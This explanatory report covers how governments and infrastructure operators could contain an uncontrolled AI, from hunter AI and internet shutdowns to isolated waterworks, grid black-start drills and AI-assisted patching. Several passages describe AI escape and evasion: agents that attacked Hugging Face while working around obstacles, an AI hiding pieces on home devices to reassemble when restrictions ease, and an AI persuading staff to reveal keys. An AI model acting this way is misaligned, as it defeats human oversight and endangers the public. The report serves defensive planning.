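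A government could fight the AI with other AI. Programs that copy themselves from computer to computer, which Vermeer calls "digital vermin", could use up the processing power that the attacker needs. A "hunter/killer" AI could instead search for copies of the attacker and delete them. Both would have to be very good at breaking into computers, which looks more achievable now than it did in 2025 because AI agents have taken over whole simulated networks.

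Keeping control of the defensive AI would be harder. A hunter might need as much freedom as the AI it was hunting, and the restrictions that kept it safe could make it lose. Engineers could build an off switch into the vermin, but the attacker might find it and use it. The vermin might also slow down the hospital and power company computers they were meant to protect. The defenders' main advantage is computing power, because they could run a hunter on entire data centres while the attacker had to steal what it used. Vermeer thinks such tools are more likely to work than the other two options, but they are still speculative.

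Disconnecting the internet could stop the AI from spreading and keep its copies from coordinating. The internet has no central switch, so Vermeer looks at three ways to do it:

- **Routes.** Networks constantly tell their neighbours which addresses they can reach. If the giant companies at the core of the internet all withdrew this information at once, most of it would become unreachable. But most of those companies are probably based outside the United States, and nearly all would have to take part.
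- **Names.** Twelve organisations run the 13 root servers at the top of the system that translates web addresses into numerical ones. Nine are based in the United States and the others in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, so this looks more practical. However, many networks keep their own copies of the directory, and most lookups would probably go on working for about a day.
- **Cables.** There are more than 1,000 exchange points where networks connect, and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. Private links and satellites would still carry some of it.

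A capable AI could probably cope with these measures better than people could. It could use numerical addresses directly, while most people wouldn't know how to reach their bank without its domain name. Disconnection would also only contain the AI, and people would still have to find and delete its copies without using the internet to organise the work. Meanwhile, payments, public safety and many industrial control systems would be disrupted.

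The last option is a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a danger that a congressional committee discussed in 2008. A nuclear warhead detonated in space creates a pulse that causes sudden high voltages in wires on the ground. At its standard peak strength of 50,000 volts per metre, the pulse would produce 500 volts in a wire one centimetre long, which could destroy small electronic components. But a metal-clad building without windows reduces the field tenfold, which would cut the voltage in the same wire to about 50 volts, so large data centres of this kind may be fairly well protected.

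Each explosion would produce a strong field over only about 100,000 square kilometres. A government would need about 150 explosions to cover a tenth of the world's land, or 15 million square kilometres, with pauses between them to let the atmosphere recover. The explosions would look like a first strike to other nuclear powers, which might retaliate.

Even without retaliation, the pulses could wreck power grids and cause the long blackout that the government feared from the attacker, while leaving many shielded computers intact. Vermeer considers it extremely unlikely that all the conditions for success could be met.

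These three methods are poor partly because the study requires them to work globally and without allies. If governments planned together before a crisis, they could use many smaller measures at once, such as isolating particular networks and cutting power to particular data centres. Vermeer also concludes that prevention matters most, since there may be no good remedy afterwards.

### Matching the response to the threat

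*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) suggests choosing a response based on what the AI needs to survive. It lists data centres, networks, robots, factories and electricity, ordered roughly from least to most harmful to people if a government shut them down. An AI would need all five to operate worldwide, though fewer might be enough in one region.

The framework has three classes of containment:

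| Class | How far the restrictions go | For an accident | For a hostile AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | One data centre at most | Automatic off switches and points where a person must approve | Closer monitoring and isolation of particular systems |
| 1 | Significant limits on networks, computing or robots | Emergency shutdowns by regulators and division of national networks | Network shutdowns and denial of computing power, with international help |
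| 2 | Widespread shutdown of critical infrastructure | Coordinated shutdowns in several countries | Shutdown of power and factories, despite catastrophic harm |

An accident might involve several AI systems reacting to each other faster than people can follow. Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers for such cases, like the rules stock exchanges use to halt trading automatically when prices fall too fast. Because nothing in an accident is trying to get around it, a circuit breaker can slow things down and give people time to investigate, and it is easy to reset.

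A hostile AI would adapt, so officials would have to move from limited measures to harsher ones if the limited ones failed. Each stage would require more senior approval. Officials would keep each measure in place until they had confirmed that the danger was over.

Automatic cut-offs can also do harm, as they did in the Spanish blackout, when power plants disconnected one after another. An attacker that knew what triggers these cut-offs might set them off deliberately to cause an outage. Gruetzemacher considers automatic triggers generally unsuitable for class 2, because a false alarm would be so destructive.

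A bigger difficulty is that officials would have to know whether they were facing an accident or an adversary, and the framework leaves detection and verification to others. The distinction may not be clear. OpenAI's agents had a harmless task when they attacked Hugging Face, which suggests an accident, but they also worked around obstacles and helped each other, as an adversary would.

Ending a shutdown too soon could undo its benefits. Gruetzemacher imagines an AI that hides pieces of itself on thousands of home devices, along with a simple program that monitors the news and reassembles the AI when it detects that restrictions are easing. The surest protection would be to leave the networks off or replace the equipment, at enormous expense. A government considering a shutdown must therefore weigh the cost of maintaining it throughout the search for those hidden pieces, which could take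 weeks.

### When is a shutdown worth its cost?

A simple calculation shows how the cost of a shutdown affects the decision. The numbers here are invented. Suppose an unopposed attack would do 1,000 units of harm, and a shutdown would cost 100 and stop the attack half the time. Let p be the chance that the threat is real. The expected harm is then:

- without a shutdown: 1,000p
- with a shutdown: 100 + 500p

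The shutdown is worthwhile when 500p is greater than 100, so p must be above 20%. If the shutdown cost only 50, the threshold would be 10%.

| Chance that the threat is real | Expected harm, no shutdown | With a shutdown costing 100 | With a shutdown costing 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 125 | 75 |
| 10% | 100 | 150 | 100 |
| 20% | 200 | 200 | 150 |
| 40% | 400 | 300 | 250 |

In general, if a shutdown costs C and succeeds with probability s, and the attack would do harm L, the shutdown is worthwhile when:

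p > C / (s × L)

The more a society depends on its networks, the higher the cost of shutting them down (C), and the stronger the evidence a government needs to justify a shutdown. In this example, a shutdown that cost more than 500 would not be worthwhile even if the threat were certain.

Dependence also increases the harm an attack could do. If the cost of a shutdown (C) and the harm from the attack (L) both doubled, the threshold would stay at 20%. The threshold rises when dependence raises C by a larger proportion than L. That seems likely if the AI could do most of its harm in other ways, or if it planned to keep the networks running for its own use.

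Political pressure would probably raise the threshold for a shutdown further. At a threshold of 20%, a government would be right to shut down the networks even if four out of five such alarms turned out to be false. Few leaders would want to explain the first false alarm to people who had lost wages or a relative in hospital because of the shutdown, and the public might not cooperate the next time.

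Waiting for better evidence is risky because the AI may spread in the meantime and become harder to stop. Suppose officials first put the chance of a real threat at 15%. That is below the 20% threshold for ordering a shutdown, so they wait. A week later, new evidence has raised their estimate to 35%, but the AI has spread, and a shutdown would now work only a quarter of the time. Because a shutdown is less likely to work, the threshold has risen to 40%, so they still don't act.

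If the shutdown had cost 50, they would have ordered it on the first day. Gruetzemacher therefore treats resilience as part of the response to an uncontrolled AI, since leaders are more likely to order a shutdown that people can live through. Resilience might also deter an AI that was considering an attack, though one that expected its developers to replace it soon might take the risk anyway. A government can reduce the harm from a shutdown in advance, for example by making sure waterworks and hospitals can run for several weeks without the internet.

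## How can essential services run without trusted networks?

Engineers can prepare a plant to run with its outside connections cut, install devices that stop machinery from wrecking itself whatever commands the software sends, and train staff to work the equipment by hand. These measures don't depend on detecting or identifying the attacker, so they could limit the damage from an AI as well as a person. A small waterworks can adopt most of them, but a national power grid is much harder to simplify. The best-documented test of restarting a grid under attack used a few miniature substations on an island.

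### Cutting the connections

If a plant's control computers share equipment with the office, an intruder who gets into the office email may need only a few more steps to reach the pump controls. Separation removes the shared equipment. Australian Signals Directorate (2026), guidance from Australia's cyber intelligence agency and its partners abroad, sets a strict standard which requires that the two networks share no switch, router or server, and that nobody on the office side can control the plant's generators or backup batteries. Isolation is the ability to disconnect the separated plant from everything else and keep it running.

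A plant can look separate from the office network but still depend on it to check passwords, look up machine addresses, store backups or set clocks. Disconnecting the plant may then cause the outage operators were trying to prevent. The directorate recommends regular tests that isolate all vital systems at once, because disconnecting them one at a time can miss these dependencies.

Full separation means buying and maintaining a second set of network equipment, and engineers can no longer diagnose faults from their desks. A one-way gateway can still send production figures to managers, but many programs wait for a reply to each message, so a badly installed gateway can disrupt the plant. Some companies instead separate the networks with software settings on shared switches. This is cheap but weak, because an intruder who takes over a switch can reverse the settings.

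An isolated plant also misses security updates, and its staff have to carry files in on memory sticks. Stuxnet probably reached Iran's disconnected centrifuges on one.

WaterISAC's *CISA, Partners Publish OT Isolation Guidance* acknowledges that many utilities can't physically isolate every site. (WaterISAC shares security warnings among American water utilities.) A company with sixty pumping stations across a county can rarely afford its own cable to each, so it rents links from a telephone company. The directorate advises treating those links as hostile and encrypting everything that crosses them with a dedicated device, not the encryption built into the controllers. Encryption makes it much harder to read or forge a command, but anyone who disables the telephone network still cuts the link, so each station has to be able to run alone.

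### Three months alone

In October 2025, the Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* set operators two goals: being able to isolate their vital operational technology for three months while maintaining critical services, and being able to rebuild it quickly if an attacker damages it. CISA launched its own CI Fortify programme in the United States in May 2026. According to Cybersecurity Dive, it asked operators to prepare to run in isolation "for weeks to months".

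CISA tells operators to assume that in a conflict their telephone, internet and supplier connections will be unreliable and that attackers will already have some access to their operational technology. Isolating a pumping station would cut an AI agent off from the data centre where its model runs, and the station's own computers are far too weak to run a leading model. But the agent could already have left behind a simple program that needs no further instructions, so operators also have to be able to find and replace whatever it changed.

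Planning starts with the customers least able to tolerate an interruption, such as hospitals and military bases. The operator sets a target for them in megawatts or in gallons of water a day, then identifies the smallest set of equipment that can meet it. Next it records every connection to that equipment, including links that contractors use for repairs. An electricity company can supply one customer before another, but water systems generally aren't built to do that, as CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, pointed out.

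The joint guidance of July 2026 includes a plan for an imaginary electricity transmission company, which cuts its connections in stages as the threat grows:

| Stage | What the company disconnects | Likely inconvenience |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Staff working from home | Engineers have to travel to work |
| 2 | Remote access from its own offices | They have to go to the control room |
| 3 | All links between office and plant networks | Managers lose live figures |
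| 4 | Less important links to other companies' plants | Some coordination moves to telephone or radio |
| 5 | Every remaining link | The plant runs alone |

The company decides in advance what will trigger each stage and keeps a paper copy of the plan. The early stages cause so little disruption that the company can use them on suspicion alone, which helps it act before anyone has identified the attacker.

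To prepare for recovery, CISA also wants staff to rehearse replacing equipment and switching to manual control. Crowell & Moring's *CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience*, a law firm's summary, notes that some software has to contact a licensing server before it will run. Without a connection, a technician with a perfect backup and a new computer might still be unable to start the program.

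Three months is an ambitious target. The German blackout study estimated that a waterworks' generator fuel would last about five days, and an isolated waterworks would still need deliveries of diesel and chemicals. The directorate advises operators to check that their contracts give them priority for support, though a supplier may have promised the same priority to all its customers. CISA was only starting its first pilot assessments in May 2026. The regional offices that support these assessments had lost many staff, although CISA had permission to hire 329 people across the agency.

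### Designing out the worst outcome

An attack on a plant can go unrecognised, but a mechanical limit on the machinery works whether the cause is an attack or an ordinary fault. In 2026 the water authority in Clayton County, Georgia, seemed to have an ordinary pump-station failure, with low pressure and a precautionary boil-water notice. Control Global's *Water utilities make water, not packets* reports that the authority later disclosed it was investigating unauthorised cyber activity as a possible cause.

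Idaho National Laboratory has built a method around such limits. In a 2007 test, its researchers wrecked a large diesel generator using only computer commands. Its method, consequence-driven cyber-informed engineering, assumes that a skilled and determined attacker will get into the network. According to the laboratory's *Consequence-driven Cyber-informed engineering*, the missing element was "a physical backstop" to prevent or lessen the damage.

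The laboratory's training material for small utilities includes a case study of a booster station, which raises the pressure in a water main so that water reaches customers uphill. One version is Lampe and Wright's *Cyber-Informed Engineering Water Booster Pump Station Case Study Slides* (2024). The example below applies the method's four phases to a similar station, with invented numbers.

**Phase 1** ranks the possible physical outcomes, leaving aside for now how anyone might cause them. Slides published by APWA, the American Public Works Association, list six criteria for judging them. A team might score each outcome from 0 to 5 on every criterion:

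| Criterion | Blank screens | Pumps stopped for a day | Burst main and ruined pumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area affected | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Number of systems hit | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Cost | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Duration | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Danger to people | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Loss of trust in the system | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 6 | 14 | 22 |

The burst main comes first, so the team works on that.

**Phase 2** maps everything that outcome depends on. Buddenbohm and Freeman call this a system-of-systems analysis in *CCE Phase 2*. For the booster station, it would cover the pumps, the controller, the cloud service that monitors them, the contractor's remote connection, and the people who hold the drawings.

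In **Phase 3**, a defender looks at the station as an attacker would and works out what knowledge and access each route to the burst main would require. The purpose is to find points that all the routes share. Here the routes might begin in many different computers, but they all end with a sudden change in the speed of the water.

**Phase 4** removes the danger at that shared point if possible. Water in a long pipe is heavy, and stopping it abruptly sends a pressure wave along the pipe, which engineers call water hammer. The rise in pressure is

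ΔP = ρ × c × Δv

where ρ is the density of water (1,000 kilograms per cubic metre), c is the speed of the wave (about 1,000 metres per second in an iron pipe) and Δv is the change in the water's speed. If water moving at 1.5 metres per second stops at once, the pressure rises by 1.5 million pascals, or 15 bar. A main that normally runs at 6 bar and can withstand 16 would briefly reach 21.

Now suppose the main is 2,000 metres long and engineers fit a valve with a mechanical damper, so that it can't close in less than 30 seconds. If the water slows evenly over that time, the pressure rises by

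ρ × length × Δv ÷ time = 1,000 × 2,000 × 1.5 ÷ 30 = 100,000 pascals

That is 1 bar, and the pipe survives. A real valve doesn't slow the water quite evenly, so the peak would be higher, but the controller can't make the damper move faster.

The APWA slides suggest another protection, a pressure switch after each pump, wired to that pump's controls. The switch should cut off the motor directly, without waiting for software. But stopping a motor suddenly can itself cause water hammer, so the station may also need a heavy flywheel or an air-filled tank to make the change more gradual. Walker argues in *Independent Cyber-Physical Safety Systems Can Protect from Physical Infrastructure Failures* that such protection should be independent of the ordinary controls.

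The team then plans how to detect, respond to and recover from the attacks that are still possible. The worst remaining outcome is that an attacker stops the pumps, which scores 14 instead of 22. This would disrupt the town briefly, but it wouldn't have to wait for new pumps.

### What the method leaves unsolved

The laboratory's full service takes 9 to 12 months, with about four to six site meetings of two or three days each and 8 to 12 video calls (Idaho National Laboratory, 2021). The United States has roughly 50,000 community water systems, so very few of them can receive this service. Idaho National Laboratory's *CIE Workbook for Hands-On Workshop* (2026) offers small utilities a lighter exercise, also based on a booster station.

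Peterson (2021), in *Consequence and INL's CCE*, liked much of CCE but was disappointed that reducing consequences was not its main purpose. CCE's promoters had said for more than two years that a well-resourced attacker would get in whatever the owner did. If they are right, some of the effort spent tracing the attacker's routes might be better spent on valves and switches to limit the damage. Engineering judgement may be enough at a simple pumping station, but at a refinery the team may need to trace those routes to discover which limits matter.

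Without a year of analysis, a small utility can choose pipes and valves that are stronger than it needs, as builders often do with steel I-beams.

Mechanical limits fail in ordinary ways. A relief valve can rust shut, or a technician tired of false alarms may bypass a switch and forget to reconnect it. Engineers can test for these faults by raising the pressure until the device acts, which takes time and sometimes interrupts the service. Protective systems that run on software are more vulnerable to intruders. In 2017 hackers reached the programmable safety controllers of a Saudi petrochemical plant, and the plant then shut down.

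Protective devices usually work by shutting something down. That is a worthwhile tradeoff at a single pumping station, but on a power grid it can spread a failure, as it did in Spain.

### Working the pumps by hand

In November 2023, hackers calling themselves Cyber Av3ngers put a message on the screens of the water utility in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. Staff ran the equipment manually and customers kept their water, according to Water Online (2025). The article notes that decades-old analogue equipment makes it easy to return to manual control, but calls this "only a temporary advantage" because new systems will rely on networked controls.

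Manual operation takes many more people than most utilities employ. A hypothetical town uses 100 cubic metres of water an hour, and its pump delivers 200. Its tower holds 1,000 cubic metres, and staff want to keep it at least 40% full. The tower gains 100 cubic metres an hour when the pump is on and loses 100 when it is off, so it takes six hours to fill from 40% and another six to fall back. Someone therefore has to visit four times a day to switch the pump on or off.

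A company with 30 such stations would need 120 visits a day. If each worker can make eight visits in a shift, the company would have to staff 15 shifts a day for work that a few people normally supervise from one room.

A simple automatic control would make most of those visits unnecessary. Each metre of water in the tower adds about a tenth of a bar of pressure at the bottom, so a mechanical pressure switch can start the pump when the tower is low and stop it when it is full. With a switch at every station, staff might check each station once a day, and the 30 visits would take about four shifts. The switch has no software for an intruder to change, though this also means it can't adjust pumping to the price of electricity.

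The APWA slides describe manual operation as a "lost art". In one exercise, staff discuss how they would run their plant without automation and list the procedures and resources they would need. The exercise costs little and is likely to reveal missing keys and seized valves. A drill in which people actually run the plant is a better test, but a few hours in good weather with everybody on duty is much less demanding than a three-month conflict.

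### Backups, spare equipment and clocks

Offline copies of software and settings cost little to make and let a utility rebuild its computers after an attacker wipes them. But the copies can be out of date or contain the intruder's software. Intruders had been active at the large Polish heat and power plant for about nine months before they tried to destroy its data, so a utility would want some copies more than nine months old. It would then have to redo any changes made since.

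Rebuilding takes longer when there are more devices. If a utility had to reload 200 controllers at two hours each, five technicians working ten-hour days would need eight days. If 20 of the controllers were beyond repair and the utility had 5 spares, staff would have to run 15 sites by hand until replacements arrived, which could take longer if other utilities were ordering the same model.

Large power transformers are the hardest items to replace. They change the voltage where power enters or leaves the main grid, can weigh several hundred tonnes and cost millions of dollars each. Most are built to order, and buyers have recently waited two years or more. Spares reduce that wait, but a spare built for one pair of voltages may be useless at a substation that uses another. In a 2012 trial, the US Department of Homeland Security and its partners moved three specially designed emergency transformers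 from St Louis to Houston and had them running within a week, though the crews had open roads, working telephones and only one site to repair.

Dubber and Lazar want governments and companies to keep analogue backups as well, such as paper copies of critical records, manual signalling systems and recovery instructions that don't require a network. They argue that if an AI had spread through most networks, these might be the only reliable way to coordinate repairs. A remote attacker can't alter a paper map, but someone has to update it whenever the pipes change, and a crew using an old one could go to the wrong valve.

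Crews also need a way to talk. A utility can buy its own radios and repeaters and run them on batteries or generators. But radio signals can be jammed, and companies with different radios may be unable to reach each other, so they need to practice together.

Timing is easier to overlook. If mobile masts lose the satellite time signal, their backup clocks have to keep them in step, in some networks to within about 1.5 millionths of a second. These are rough figures for clocks that drift at a steady rate:

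| Type of local clock | Drift per day, in millionths of a second | Time until it is 1.5 millionths out |
|---|---|---|
| Good quartz | 8.6 | About 4 hours |
| Rubidium | 0.86 | Less than 2 days |
| Caesium | 0.043 | About 5 weeks |

A caesium clock costs tens of thousands of dollars, so operators can't put one at every mast. They can keep a few at central sites and send the time through their own cables, as long as the cables and the equipment along them still work.

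### Running part of a grid alone

A town with its own generators can sometimes disconnect from a failing grid and supply itself. Nazari and colleagues review research on where to put small generators and how to rearrange a local network so the most important customers keep power. Much of that research uses remotely controlled switches and detailed live measurements, which an attacker might disable or falsify. Nazari and colleagues also note that physically strengthening a grid, for instance by burying lines, is expensive.

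Small grids are harder to keep stable. Starting a one-megawatt pump adds 10% to demand on an island that was using ten megawatts, but would have added about 0.004% on Spain's grid just before the 2025 blackout. An island therefore needs spare generating capacity, and its operators have to switch large machines on in a careful order.

### Restarting a grid under attack

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, spent four years developing tools for a black start during a cyberattack. The programme, RADICS, aimed to restore electricity within seven days of a major attack, according to Daily Energy Insider's *Perspecta Labs assists DARPA with simulated cyberattack on Plum Island*. It held seven exercises between 2017 and 2020. The first two took place in laboratories, and several later ones took place on Plum Island, a federal research site near Long Island where DARPA could isolate a section of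 grid.

The fourth exercise, in November 2018, involved more than 100 people. The scenario began a month into a national blackout, when the backup batteries at power stations and substations were drained. Two fictional utilities each had to start from a diesel generator and restore power to one substation after another while a team of hackers attacked them. They also had to keep power flowing to an old laboratory that stood in for a vital national facility. Inflatable dancing figures on the building showed whether it had electricity.

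*Grid planners put 'black start' technology to the test* (Sobczak, 2018) reported that one utility in the test first restored power by sending workers to flip switches by hand, as Ukraine's companies had done. On the sixth day, an attack knocked out one of the two utilities. By the end of the seventh, the operators had restored power at the laboratory (*Pentagon Researchers Test 'Worst-Case Scenario' Attack on US Power Grid*, Defense One, 2018).

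That success is weaker evidence than it sounds. The hackers made their attacks harder whenever the defenders did well, so the defenders were almost bound to finish just in time. The organisers wanted to find the limits of the tools, and the problems they found are more informative:

- Researchers spent a whole day pursuing an attack that turned out to be an ordinary quirk of the grid.
- Rain grounded a balloon that was meant to detect where electricity was flowing.
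- Many tools needed their inventors on hand. That meant a delay of an hour or two for the ferry, but in a national blackout a few experts might take days to reach each site.

Some of the tools took physical measurements instead of relying on the grid's digital messages, which an attacker could have falsified. The teams' telephones used local networks with no link to the internet. Another DARPA project contributed a sensor that detects the faint radio signals a controller emits and raises an alarm if they don't match the signals its normal software produces.

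The final exercise, in October 2020, lasted five days and linked three utilities. DARPA's *Technologies to Rapidly Restore the Electrical Grid after Cyberattack Come Online* (2021) reports that volunteers from power companies and the National Guard ran the tools themselves, which addressed the shortage of experts, and that the tools detected threats on the test grid. Twelve private organisations sent teams over the last two years of the programme, and at least one tool went into commercial use.

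DARPA also noted that responders still had no good way to examine an infected grid device without removing it, and that if control-room software failed, engineers could spend weeks modelling tens of thousands of points on the grid by hand. A prototype from Carnegie Mellon University could do the modelling in seconds or minutes on a laptop.

The exercises are good evidence that trained people can restart a small grid while human hackers interfere. The lines on Plum Island carried 13.2 kilovolts, while those on a national grid carry several hundred and are long, which makes voltage much harder to control. The exercises took place before capable AI agents existed. An AI adversary might attack every substation in a region at once, so the outcome would depend on the number of trained crews.

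### Limits that apply even to a superintelligence

All of these measures could fail against an attacker that finds flaws that engineers have not anticipated. In their 2025 RAND paper, *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, Vermeer and Heitzenrater argue that even a superintelligence would have to obey the laws of physics and mathematics. They propose building security on three kinds of limit: how much anyone can compute, how much a message can reveal, and how far software can affect physical objects. They offer this as a hypothesis for engineers to test.

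In one example, Alice sends Bob a message that an AI called AIvan wants to read. The more capable AIvan is assumed to be, the more defences Alice and Bob add. They take their secret keys offline, shield their equipment from radio signals and adopt encryption designed to resist quantum computers. Most encryption relies on problems that mathematicians believe are hard but haven't proved are hard, so a sufficiently good mathematician might find a shortcut. The last defence is the one-time pad, which doesn't rely on an unproved assumption of this kind.

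Suppose a control centre sends a pumping station 1 for "start" and 0 for "stop", and a courier has given both sites the same secret list of coin tosses. The centre reverses the digit if the next toss on the list is heads and leaves it alone if the toss is tails. Someone who intercepts a 1 can't tell whether the command was to start or stop, however intelligent they are, because heads and tails were equally likely. Both sites then cross out that toss and never use it again.

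The pad has to be as long as all the messages combined, which is easier to manage than it used to be. A station that exchanges 100 bytes every five seconds would use about 630 megabytes a year, which fits on a cheap memory card. But an attacker who can't read a digit can still reverse it in transit, turning "start" into "stop", so the messages also need a code that reveals tampering. The pad also gives no protection if the attacker already controls the computer at either end.

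Vermeer and Heitzenrater recognise that an AI might get around such defences by persuading or deceiving an employee into handing over the list. They propose requiring several people to approve an important action, because persuasion is uncertain and every attempt risks exposure. If an AI had a 10% chance of persuading any one person, it would have a 0.1% chance of persuading three, provided the chances were independent. They often wouldn't be, since one convincing lie about an emergency might work on all three. Even with independent chances, an AI that tried this at 1,000 pumping stations would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at one or more. But it would probably gain only one, and someone at the other 999 might raise the alarm.

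*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult, but we should try*, a commentary on the proposal, objects that human attackers have already beaten many of these safeguards. Stuxnet crossed an air gap, and attackers can persuade people to reveal passwords. Reviewing every important system could take years, while AI might improve much faster. An AI could also choose from a huge number of targets, including weapons, cars and power stations. The commentary still argues that the idea is worth pursuing, partly because such defences would work no matter who built the AI.

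These objections are stronger against secrets than against mechanical limits. A password is useless once an attacker has it, whereas a damper on a valve works even if the attacker has the full drawings. An AI would have to persuade someone to go and remove it. Gruetzemacher builds on the RAND proposal, suggesting that people keep a physical means of rapidly shutting down all large power plants. No cyberattack could bypass it, and restarting a plant would require two people. That would help contain an AI, but it would also give saboteurs with access to the site a quick way to cause a blackout.

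### Why operators haven't done all this already

Engineers have recommended separate networks and manual fallbacks for decades. Dubber and Lazar blame the slow progress on cost, complexity and misplaced confidence in digital defences. A utility pays for a second network, extra staff and idle spares every year, and may never need them. Steffenson expects physical safeguards to compare better on cost as AI makes monitoring and emergency repairs more expensive, because a safeguard such as a valve that can't slam shut is largely a one-off expense. Whether such a valve is worth the money probably depends on whether the plant is new or its owner would have to dig up the pipes to install it.

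Remote control lets a water company notice a leak at night and redirect water within minutes. If the company disconnected its stations permanently, small faults would affect customers for longer, and over many years those delays might do more harm than a rare attack. This is a good argument for staying connected in normal times and practising how to disconnect.

The most serious objection is that people can't run some systems by hand. Spain's grid collapsed in about 90 seconds, and solar farms and batteries rely on electronics that adjust their output many times a second. Card payments and air traffic control handle far more information than staff could manage on paper. Dubber and Lazar want systems that lose functions gradually, rather than a general return to manual work. A solar farm, for example, might fall back to a fixed, modest output under a simple local controller. It would generate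 less power than it could, and its owner would need to test the fallback regularly with the main software switched off.

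## Can defenders using AI keep pace?

Defenders using AI can probably keep pace with attackers in software that updates itself, such as phone operating systems and web browsers. They probably can't yet in power stations and waterworks. AI finds flaws much faster than people can repair them, and a plant may wait months for a chance to install a finished repair. Until then, the plant depends on isolation from outside networks, mechanical limits on its equipment, and people who can work the pumps by hand.

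### Finding flaws and fixing them

AI speeds up some parts of a defender's work far more than others:

| Step | What AI can speed up | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|
| Find a flaw | Searching millions of lines of code | Obtaining the code of a twenty-year-old controller |
| Write the fix | Drafting a change | Choosing a change that won't break other software |
| Test it | Trying the change on copies of common systems | Testing for a plant that has no copy |
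| Install it | Updating phones, browsers and cloud servers | Tracing every affected device and stopping machinery |
| Detect intruders | Reading logs and noticing odd behaviour | Checking false alarms, and watching old devices that keep no logs |
| Respond | Blocking accounts and connections in seconds | Deciding whether it is safe to stop a pump |

There is far more public evidence about the first step than about the others. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which let partners including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft search their own software with Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public. CSIS reports that Anthropic offered $100 million in credits for using the model. Within about a month, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and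 fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with an older model two versions earlier. Anthropic later added about 150 organisations, some of them in power, water and health care, according to Plushcap's *Expanding Project Glasswing*.

Anthropic also searched more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. The results for serious flaws by 22 May show where the work piled up:

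| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| The model rated them serious | 6,202 |
| People had checked them | 1,752 |
| People confirmed that they were serious | 1,094 |
| Anthropic had reported them to the projects | 530 |
| The projects had fixed them | 75 |

These figures are early, and Anthropic thought it had missed some fixes. But it also described a shortage of people. Serious flaws took two weeks to fix on average, and some project maintainers, who are often volunteers, asked Anthropic to slow down. Companies fixing their own code were quicker. In three weeks, customers used another Claude model to fix over 2,100 flaws.

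Outsiders have had trouble checking the results. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier complained that almost nothing had been fixed and that Anthropic was withholding the details. Anthropic withholds them because attackers could use details of flaws that are not yet fixed. After five months, the security company VulnCheck could not reconcile Anthropic's published records with its claim of 421 fixes, though VulnCheck still considers such tools incredibly valuable for finding flaws. In October, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that the project had not yet achieved "a sufficient reduction in cyber risk".

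Evidence about detection and response is mostly anecdotal. Mythos Preview helped one partner bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer, and AI tools helped Hugging Face's security team shut out OpenAI's agents. Neither case shows how often these tools miss intruders.

### Why a faster fix may not help a power station

A plant is exposed from the day someone has a working attack until the day its staff install the fix:

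exposure = day the fix is installed − day of the first working attack

If the fix is installed before attackers have a working attack, the exposure is zero. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a power station can update its controllers only during a yearly maintenance shutdown, most recently on day 0. Attackers develop a working attack on day 60. Without AI, the manufacturer finds the flaw on day 90 and needs 60 days to write and test a fix. The office computers have the same flaw, but staff can update them every seven days.

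| What AI speeds up | Fix ready | Office computers exposed for | Power station exposed for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Day 150 | 94 days | 305 days |
| Finding the flaw, by 60 days | Day 90 | 31 days | 305 days |
| Also writing and testing, to 5 days in total | Day 35 | 0 days | 305 days |

The station gains nothing, because its staff install the fix on day 365 in every case. If flaws instead turned up at random times of year, having the fix 115 days sooner would let staff use an earlier stop about a third of the time. But even if AI produced every fix instantly, staff would wait an average of six months for the next stop.

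Releasing a fix quickly can even make things worse for a plant that can't install it, because attackers can compare the old software with the new to find out what changed. If the manufacturer published its fix on day 35 and an attacker's AI turned it into a working attack by day 40, the station's exposure would rise to 325 days.

*Anthropic Cyber Mission enlists CrowdStrike, Hitachi to defend grids* (Constantin, 2026) notes that operators often can't take industrial systems offline, so known flaws can go unfixed for years. With a second controller, staff could update one while the other ran the machinery. They could also block the attacker's route to the flaw without touching the controller, for instance by disconnecting a modem.

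### The PHP emergency

In October 2026, PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites, needed an urgent repair. A developer had noticed signs of a flaw in how PHP handles running out of memory in 2024. Nobody knew how to exploit it, and every proposed fix had drawbacks, such as breaking other software, so the work stalled repeatedly. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) attributes the delays to the security team's need for consensus and its lack of resources.

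On 30 July 2026 the security company Calif began examining PHP using AI. Twelve days later it reported a way to take over a server, and OpenAI reported the same underlying flaw that day. The repair took 71 days, and staff eventually worked weekends and around the clock. News leaked on 20 October, two days before the planned release, so the PHP project published the fixes on 21 October.

*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that attackers made their first attempts on 17 October, before the fixes came out, and that mass activity began shortly after the release. Even a server whose owner installed the fix at once had therefore been exposed for at least four days. Many owners first had to find out whether they used PHP, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026).

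The expected wave of break-ins largely did not happen. In *PHP had a rough week for security*, Whittaker (2026) says this was mainly because the flaws were hard to exploit and because the plan to get fixes to the biggest hosting companies before the public release mostly worked. But many servers were still running the old software at the end of October.

Another critical flaw in PHP became public two days after the October release, and its fix was not due until 19 November (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*). That day, PHP's developers fixed seven critical flaws, including one that an October repair had only partly fixed. They may have had little choice but to hurry, though hurrying probably makes such mistakes more likely.

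AI also adds to the team's work. Between July and mid-October, the team published 15 flaws and dealt with more than 100 reports that were wrong, duplicated or impossible to reproduce. AI helps sort the reports, but a person makes every decision and works on every fix.

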